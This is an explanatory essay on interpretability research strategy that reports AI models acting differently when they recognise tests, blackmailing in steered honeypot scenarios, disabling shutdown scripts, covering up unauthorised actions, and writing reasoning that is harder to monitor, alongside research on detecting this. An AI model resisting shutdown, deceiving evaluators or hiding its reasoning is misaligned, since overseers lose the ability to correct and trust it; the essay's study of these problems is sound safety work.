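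A model organism would allow a better test. Researchers could train a model to misbehave at a known rate when it believes it is in real use, and to behave well when it believes it is being tested. Steering should then reproduce the known rate. They would also need a control model that recognises tests equally well but behaves the same either way. If steering made the control misbehave, the vector would have to be doing more than stopping the model from recognising the test. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained several models to act differently in evaluations, which is the starting point for such an experiment.

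Researchers could also run a check on Sonnet 4.5 itself. If they had a unit direction *u* for ethical caution, they could remove it from the steering vector *v*, using *v − (v·u)u*, and repeat the experiment. If the misbehaviour persisted, it would be harder to blame on *m*, provided that *u* captured *m* well.

Even without the confounder, it is difficult to say how much of Sonnet 4.5's improvement was real. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to test awareness. The blogger Zvi argues in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, a review of the system card, that awareness was not the main cause, because behaviour also improved when the model had no way to tell a test from ordinary use. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* points out that the steered model was still at least as aligned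 as earlier Claude models, so the results do not suggest that Sonnet 4.5 is secretly misaligned.

Anthropic draws a similar conclusion, partly from the earlier snapshot. Steering made that version misbehave more than the final one, and sometimes more than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. Anthropic infers that later training improved the model in ways unrelated to test awareness. But almost every vector stopped the earlier version from mentioning tests at all, while the final model was less sensitive to steering. Some of the final model's better behaviour could come from test awareness that the vectors failed to remove. The honeypots also closely resembled scenarios used in training, so the model may have learned how to handle that kind of situation.

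Google DeepMind describes Sonnet 4.5 as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass the test. Anthropic is more cautious and does not think strategic deception is needed to explain the results, since recognising a test might simply remind the model of its principles.

Interpretability researchers showed that the 0% score was misleading, which the DeepMind post describes as fixing a broken evaluation, but the underlying problem remained. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, it withheld full results for scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model had often recognised them as tests, and Anthropic said, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations. Anthropic also concluded from the Sonnet audit that it needed more realistic evaluations. According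 to Google DeepMind, these are hard to make cheaply because models can detect text written by other models.

### How the audit began

The Sonnet 4.5 audit is the DeepMind post's leading illustration of proxy tasks, but it did not begin with one. In an account included in the post, Lindsey says his team usually starts with an interesting question or behaviour and tries whatever tools seem promising until they understand it. He finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. The Sonnet work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. When they tried it, the model blackmailed more.

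The team could safely optimise the steering for how well it suppressed test awareness, but they had to leave the misalignment rate as an outcome to observe. Optimising for misalignment would have ruined the experiment, because someone who tries vectors until the model commits blackmail may simply find a vector for blackmail. Even the suppression of test awareness gave limited guidance. Several vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone, so the team had to explore further to understand what was happening.

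The audit may not have fully separated tuning the steering from measuring misbehaviour. Anthropic says it tuned steering strengths to maximise "observable effects" while avoiding incoherent text, which leaves open whether those effects included misbehaviour. It would be cleaner to choose the vector and its strength on one set of scenarios, based only on how they change the model's awareness of being tested, and then measure misbehaviour once on another set.

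Lindsey's other example is a project led by Christina Lu that began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. After exploring for a month or two without a clear goal, the researchers found that the direction along which the model's activations varied most seemed to represent how assistant-like the model was. This finding gave them their first objective task, which was to test whether holding the model at the assistant end of that direction would make it resist jailbreaks without losing capabilities. Lindsey thinks the project might not have produced anything if they had looked for tasks at the start.

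The two-week limit that Google DeepMind's researchers recommend would have been awkward for this project, and they accept that Lindsey's team has good reasons to relax it. The team is among the first to examine each new Claude model, so it is likely to find something interesting wherever it looks. The Google DeepMind researchers also credit the team with unusually good judgement about which leads to follow. They expect that most of their readers have neither advantage.

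### Shutdown resistance in Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind's investigation of shutdown resistance did not require access to the model's internals. The model solved mathematics problems in a computer terminal, entering a command to receive each new one. It was told that the computer would shut down if it requested another problem before finishing them all. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes it did. Some models did this even when the prompt included "please let us shut you down".

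This looks like self-preservation, and the researchers wanted to know whether it was. Their North Star was to tell whether apparently misaligned behaviour has a harmless explanation. White-box methods took substantial resources to use on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they began by reading its chain of thought. The model appeared to be confused by conflicting instructions, since shutting down would prevent it from finishing the problems. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied, and they ended the investigation.

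The changed prompt is better evidence than the chain of thought because it tests an explanation that the chain of thought only suggested. It shows that Gemini's resistance depended on how the instructions ranked the two goals. It is weaker evidence that the model had no preference for staying on, because the new instruction was more forceful as well as clearer, and a model with a mild preference might also obey an explicit order. Telling the model that the remaining problems no longer mattered would have removed the conflict without strengthening the order to shut down.

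Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clarified prompt. Google DeepMind suspects that models trained for programming treat a shutdown script as a puzzle, but could not check this without access to their internals. The explanation for Gemini therefore does not cover every model that behaves this way. The same method could still be useful for other models, but each would need its own investigation.

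### Reading transcripts and tracing causes

The DeepMind team has also studied Gemini during training. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt tasks and reinforces behaviour that earns a reward. This produces a huge number of transcripts, and the team searched those from Gemini 3 Pro for strange behaviour and signs of test awareness. They found some test awareness and apparent frustration. In one transcript the model wrote "My trust in reality is fading", and in another it produced an emoticon of someone flipping a table. The team says the work was much less productive before it had a tentative North Star.

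Transcripts are direct evidence that Gemini 3 Pro sometimes mentioned being tested, so no answer key is needed to establish this. Why it did so is a separate question. The team treated its finding as a first step, with the obvious follow-up being to find out whether training rewarded the behaviour. Searching transcripts will also miss any awareness of being tested that the model did not put into words.

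In short research updates during 2026, the team turned to how models differ and why. It reported that very simple AI agents can reliably find interesting differences in how two models behave. This task suits work on real models because anyone can check a proposed difference by giving both models new prompts, though deciding whether the difference matters for safety still takes judgement.

In another update, the team traced many of Gemini's safety-relevant traits to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The team had expected anything the model learned in reinforcement learning to appear in the transcripts from that stage, but those transcripts could also show habits the model had acquired earlier. If fine-tuning is the source, developers can try to filter out the examples that teach an unwanted trait, which the team went on to study. Filtering also tests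 the explanation, because if the trait persists after retraining without the suspect examples, either the filter missed some examples that teach it or the trait has another source.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had been the best-known advocate of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. On 3 December 2026, it announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main aims are now to detect misalignment that a model does not put into words and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team is also continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

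Researchers investigate frontier models partly because there is demand for explanations of what the models do. Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and the company needs to find out why and explain it to the public. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which features of its situation led to the decision.

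This supports the pragmatic case, since a second leading team has moved towards present-day safety problems after years of more ambitious work. The support is not fully independent, because Lindsey commented on a draft of the DeepMind post, which used his team's audit as its opening example. A change of priorities is also weaker evidence than a result, because it shows what researchers expect to be useful.

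Lindsey's other main reason is that the chain of thought is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing, which complicates the advice to start with the easiest method. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The DeepMind team had itself warned in December 2025 that monitoring written reasoning was fragile, because changes to training could accidentally make the reasoning less informative.

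The rule of trying simple methods first depends on researchers noticing when those methods fail. They will notice if a model's reasoning contains no explanation for its behaviour, but they may stop too early if it contains a plausible explanation and omits the real one. The researchers in the shutdown study reduced this risk by also changing the prompt and observing the result. A company monitoring millions of conversations cannot run an experiment on each, so it could need methods that read activations directly, even when the written reasoning looks harmless.

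One candidate is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), one of the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested on Gemma 3. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a language model turns an activation into text, and another tries to recover the activation from that text. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery but does not directly require the text to be true. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, NLAs suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so.

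Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these cases with independent methods because the descriptions could be wrong. These checks are especially important because NLAs often missed the cause of Gemma's behaviour. A model's written reasoning has been one of the easiest sources to compare with the output of a tool that reads activations. As this reasoning becomes less informative, researchers will have to rely more on experiments that change the model or its prompt, and on model organisms whose hidden thoughts they have some way of knowing.

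## The case for full understanding and for curiosity

A researcher who fully understood how a model works would not need its written reasoning. Several critics think interpretability researchers are giving up on that kind of understanding too early. Others object to choosing research by its expected usefulness at all.

### Breakthroughs and theories of change

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, made the broadest objection in a comment on Google DeepMind's post. He thinks that asking for a theory of change, and for results within ten years, steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories.

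These examples count against the North Star more than against the proxy task. Newton could not have said what his theory would be good for, but astronomers could check its predictions. A successful prediction is the kind of evidence the DeepMind team wants at the end of an exploratory project. The examples are also a biased sample, because Newton spent decades on alchemy too and we remember him for the work that succeeded.

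Ngo also complained that large parts of AI safety no longer try to solve misalignment. His examples were evaluations, forecasting and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). He accused most of the field of optimising for persuasive memos to politicians. He first called pragmatic interpretability another step in that direction, then edited his comment to say that it was significantly more principled than his other examples.

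Rohin Shah, who works on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental. He listed several kinds of work that could prevent a catastrophe, including monitoring a model's chain of thought and interpreting reasoning models, though researchers might not know in advance that they had succeeded.

Ngo then separated his complaint about political work from his doubts about engineering. He defined engineering as using whatever works to make models more aligned, and science as work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and where researchers would know beforehand if they had a solution. He considered ambitious interpretability science. Pragmatic interpretability was nominally engineering, but he feared it would drift into politics. For example, stopping models from behaving differently when tested could help developers fix them, or it could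 just produce better evidence for persuading politicians and company leaders. Shah pointed out that this definition of engineering includes much of what most people call science.

The results so far fit both descriptions. The Sonnet 4.5 audit mainly produced a better measurement, while Casademunt and Juang's method changes what a model learns, which makes it engineering by Ngo's definition.

Ngo and Shah narrowed their disagreement but did not resolve it. Ngo does not believe that everyone will die unless researchers understand intelligence deeply, and he puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%. He thinks that engineering can easily do harm as well as good, and that relying on it therefore means relying on luck. Shah accepts that any part of AI safety has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but he expects engineering as a whole to reduce risk substantially.

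Shah also found Ngo's combination of views odd. He thinks the chance of success in a complex situation usually follows a logistic curve,

*p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)*

where *x* can stand for how favourable the circumstances are. The slope of this curve is *p(1 − p)*, which is largest when *p* is one half. Someone who thinks the outcome is roughly even should therefore expect many ordinary improvements to help. Shah allowed for exceptions, one being that people can't tell which changes are improvements. That is close to Ngo's actual worry, and it is also the problem that proxy tasks are supposed to solve. How far the two disagree about pragmatic interpretability depends largely on how much they trust the proxies.

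Another commenter doubted that curiosity was a safe guide, because it had also driven much of the progress that made AI dangerous. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand thinking, and that deep learning researchers set that goal aside in favour of scores that were easier to measure. He admitted that such an explanation is easy to fit to events afterwards.

### Galileo's telescope

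David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab at Northeastern University, compares pragmatic interpretability to the work of Venetian artisans who had learned to grind fine glass into spectacles (*In Defense of Curiosity*, 2025). In 1609 Galileo used such glass to build a telescope and showed the Venetian senators ships still too far away to see with the naked eye, and they doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, for no practical reason, and discovered the moons of Jupiter.

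A reader named Davi objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he had long been working on the deepest scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed, added context about Copernicus to the essay, and wrote that some questions are more important than others.

With this correction, the story is closer to Google DeepMind's advice to explore in a promising setting. Galileo had a question that mattered and an instrument that could help answer it. He also depended on the practical glassmakers, so the story isn't evidence for one kind of work over the other. Bau's remaining objection is about goals. He wants to know what thinking and belief are, whether or not the answers are useful, and he thinks the most important purpose of interpretability is to help people understand more in a world full of intelligent machines. A researcher with these goals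 would have little reason to adopt a North Star about AGI safety.

Researchers at Google DeepMind disagree about how much priority undirected science should get, but they expect that the field already has too much of it, because many researchers find it the most appealing work. They also think it is harder to work out which ideas are great than to persist with one.

They offer no count to support this, and the balance has since changed: Anthropic's interpretability team is also moving towards near-term safety problems. What the next researcher should do depends on what everyone else is doing, so the case for moving people out of curiosity-driven work is probably weaker than it was in December 2025.

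### Full understanding as a goal

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in a personal capacity four days after the DeepMind post. He compares studying a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the resulting picture can be misleading. A proper debugger shows the programmer many wrong assumptions at once. The Sonnet 4.5 audit is a good example of the problem, because it was unclear what the steering vectors had changed.

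Gao also argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models, and that someone who knows why an alignment method works has a better idea of when it will stop working. He says many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point, and that their users are just hoping they last long enough.

The Google DeepMind team expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to today's language models, at least if they arrive soon. It also doubts that anyone can predict which basic findings will carry over. It suggests working on topics that have stayed relevant for years, such as superposition. Even that is less safe than it sounds, because within a year a prominent researcher was arguing that the field had misunderstood superposition.

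Gao agrees that a field needs feedback but thinks ambitious work already has it. In one of his measures, researchers replace a model's activations with those predicted from a written explanation, then check whether the model still performs well. Another measure, circuit faithfulness, tests whether a small set of a network's parts, called a circuit, accounts for some behaviour. If it does, the behaviour should survive when researchers disable everything else and break when they disable the circuit.

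The result depends on how researchers disable the other parts. A common method, mean ablation, replaces each activation in those parts with its average. If researchers take the average over examples of the task, it can still carry information that all the examples share, such as the presence of two names. Averaging over the model's general training text instead removes most of this information. Causal scrubbing, which is stricter still, swaps activations between inputs that are equivalent according to the explanation, so performance drops if the explanation leaves out a relevant difference.

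In 2022, researchers found a circuit for completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". It had over two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500. The researchers did not try to explain the model's other main component, its MLP layers. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Their explanations also pass a slightly harder test of faithfulness, which uses averages from general training text.

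The comparison favours the newer circuits because Gao's team trained new models to have sparse connections, while the 2022 researchers had to explain an existing model. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that his methods could be extended to existing models. He says the methods can't scale to frontier models, but he hopes researchers would learn from a fully interpretable GPT-1 (OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018) how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

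Faithfulness is a better measure than an SAE's reconstruction score because it tests a claim about what produces a behaviour. However, more than one circuit might pass the test, so competing explanations can remain. It also doesn't establish how faithful a circuit must be before a safety researcher can rely on it. According to Gao, every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures, so researchers have to use weaker ones and gradually make them harder. This leaves the field room to improve, but it is also evidence that full understanding is far away.

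### Can anyone understand a whole model?

One person who replied to Gao doubted that the goal was possible. A language model absorbs more detail about the world than any human can hold. Even someone who only had to answer one question at a time, with no time limit, would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates their answer, which again requires knowing the whole model. The remaining option is a good argument that falls short of proof. The commenter saw little reason to call that ambitious rather than pragmatic, and had become less optimistic about it because when parts of a model are disabled, other parts compensate.

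This is a strong objection to the literal goal but a weaker one to the research. The same commenter liked most ambitious projects, wanted the field to include them, and thought many were more likely than pragmatic work to apply to very different AI systems.

Another reply gave a reason to want the ambitious programme even if pragmatic methods work well today. Many safety methods find a signal of bad behaviour and then optimise against it, which rewards models for hiding the signal. Researchers can slow this down by using the signal to choose between training methods instead of training on it, but they can't remove the incentive. If they understood what causes the behaviour, they could correct the cause, and might have a signal that is harder to hide. Another commenter added that in the worst case a model could encrypt its thoughts, leaving nothing to monitor.

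The argument applies only when results feed back into training. Anthropic's researchers used steering to measure Sonnet 4.5's behaviour, which by itself did not train the model to hide anything. But developers want to fix the problems they find, so some feedback is hard to avoid. An ambitious method would face the same pressure once developers trained against it, and nobody has yet shown that it would hold up better on a large model.

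### Models with a few hundred parameters

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that develops theory for AI alignment, gave the ambitious programme a concrete test with *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC's researchers more or less fully understood a model with 32 parameters, but failed to do the same for one with 432 despite substantial effort.

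Both models read a sequence of numbers and give the position of the second largest. At each step, the model updates a list of neuron values *h* using the next number *x*:

*hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(Whₜ + vxₜ)*

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The 432-parameter model has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time.

ARC treats an explanation of a model as an estimate of the model's performance, deduced from its weights instead of from examples. To decide whether an explanation amounts to full understanding, the researchers measure, in bits, how surprising the facts they had to check in the weights were, and add whatever surprise remains about the model's performance. They consider the model fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it.

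A still smaller model, with ten parameters and two inputs, shows how this works. The researchers checked the signs and sizes of its weights (14 bits), made four comparisons between coefficients (4 bits), and found two pairs of coefficients equal to within one part in 2¹¹ (22 bits). From these facts they deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The total of about 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that training required. But their method checks each region of the model's behaviour separately, and the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

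In the 432-parameter model, ARC found five neurons that keep track of the largest number so far, in some cases leaving out one recent number. ARC used this idea to design a 22-neuron model by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained model have dense connections, and the researchers could not use what they knew to estimate that model's accuracy adequately.

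They therefore set the easier challenge of estimating the accuracy as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to match because running the model on just 10,000 random sequences estimates its accuracy with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points.

Readers have made progress since. One described four neurons very accurately using only the largest and second-largest numbers seen so far, but had not examined ten others. Another, Keane, grouped the neurons by role and found that the network becomes much simpler once you know which neurons are active at each step. An ARC researcher thought this was getting close, but asked for an estimate deduced from the weights instead of from observed activity. Neither reader gave one in that discussion.

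ARC's failure to fully explain a model with 432 parameters is discouraging for anyone who hopes to understand one with billions. It is weaker evidence against less demanding kinds of understanding, because ARC's standard is unusually strict. Its researchers learned enough to build a better model and still counted their explanation as incomplete.

ARC's challenge also resembles a proxy task, since it has an objective score and a simple baseline to beat. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) makes its use for safety clearer. Winer hopes to follow the structure a model acquires during training, use it to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour, and train the model to lower that estimate. If a model fails once in a billion cases, testers would need about a billion samples to expect a single failure, while an estimate based on the weights might not need any. This is one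 of the better pragmatic arguments for ambitious work, because random testing for such rare failures takes too many samples to be practical. However, it is still a plan, and training against the estimate could lower it without making the model safer.

### Are neurons legible after all?

The ambitious side received more encouraging news in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had been wrong to give up on single neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. One famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape common to both.

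He blames most of the apparent mess on poor tools and an old network design. When he retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with modern improvements to its architecture, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. Much of the remaining mixing comes from neurons whose original function expands in sensible steps. For example, one language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

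In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activity, counted separately) have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on how you treat weak activations and what counts as one job.

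Other researchers were sceptical. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Nanda thought Cammarata used the word "readable" too loosely.

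Further evidence came in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. When they kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the chosen parts of each layer of one model, its loss rose by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest, so anyone explaining its output would have many more neurons to examine.

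More independent support comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron added "John" both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer. An automated description of when that neuron fires did not mention "John", which supports Cammarata's complaint about poor tools.

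Legible neurons would not remove every obstacle. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) agrees that these neurons probably do not pack in extra concepts, but expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the shared channel through which a model's layers pass information. Researchers often train SAEs and probes on residual stream activations.

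A list of what each neuron does also doesn't explain what the model does. ARC's researchers knew what several neurons did in their 432-parameter model and still could not estimate its accuracy from its weights. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that interpretability was originally meant to explain unexpected behaviour and predict problems nobody had seen yet. Good descriptions of how neurons respond to ordinary text may not be enough for that. Cammarata has made it more plausible that networks have readable parts, but Google DeepMind would still want to see what a researcher can do with them. Applying that test would also be fair to SAEs, since their directions had labels too.

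### Training an AI to interpret

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the research lab Transluce, proposed a third approach in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* in December 2025. He would train AI assistants to interpret models and score the assistants on how well they predict the models' behaviour. In a Predictive Concept Decoder, an encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder answers questions about the model's behaviour using only this list. Training rewards correct answers, and people can inspect the list.

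This approach avoids the objection that no human can hold a whole model in their head, because the human asks another system for the relevant part. But it uses prediction for both training and testing, which increases the risk that an assistant learns to score well without describing the model correctly. It is useful to compare the assistant's predictions with those of an AI that sees only the transcript. In Karvonen and colleagues' study of Gemma 3, three other tools for reading activations did not predict better than such an AI, although the study did not include Predictive Concept Decoders.

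Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thought the change of direction was overdue. In a comment on the Google DeepMind post, he thanked Nanda for announcing it openly but said the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. He had been sceptical of interpretability for years and had left it out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, his 2021 research agenda. He blamed the delay partly on a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah. A reader replied that a few people's work often matters far more than most people's, so some deference may be reasonable.

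Hendrycks was right to doubt that complete reverse-engineering would come quickly. But the researchers pursuing it also developed or refined tools that safety researchers now use, including some methods for steering and auditing models, so leaving the subject out entirely would have had a downside. His complaint about the delay in testing SAEs is more convincing, because most of the simple baselines that beat them in 2025 had existed for years.
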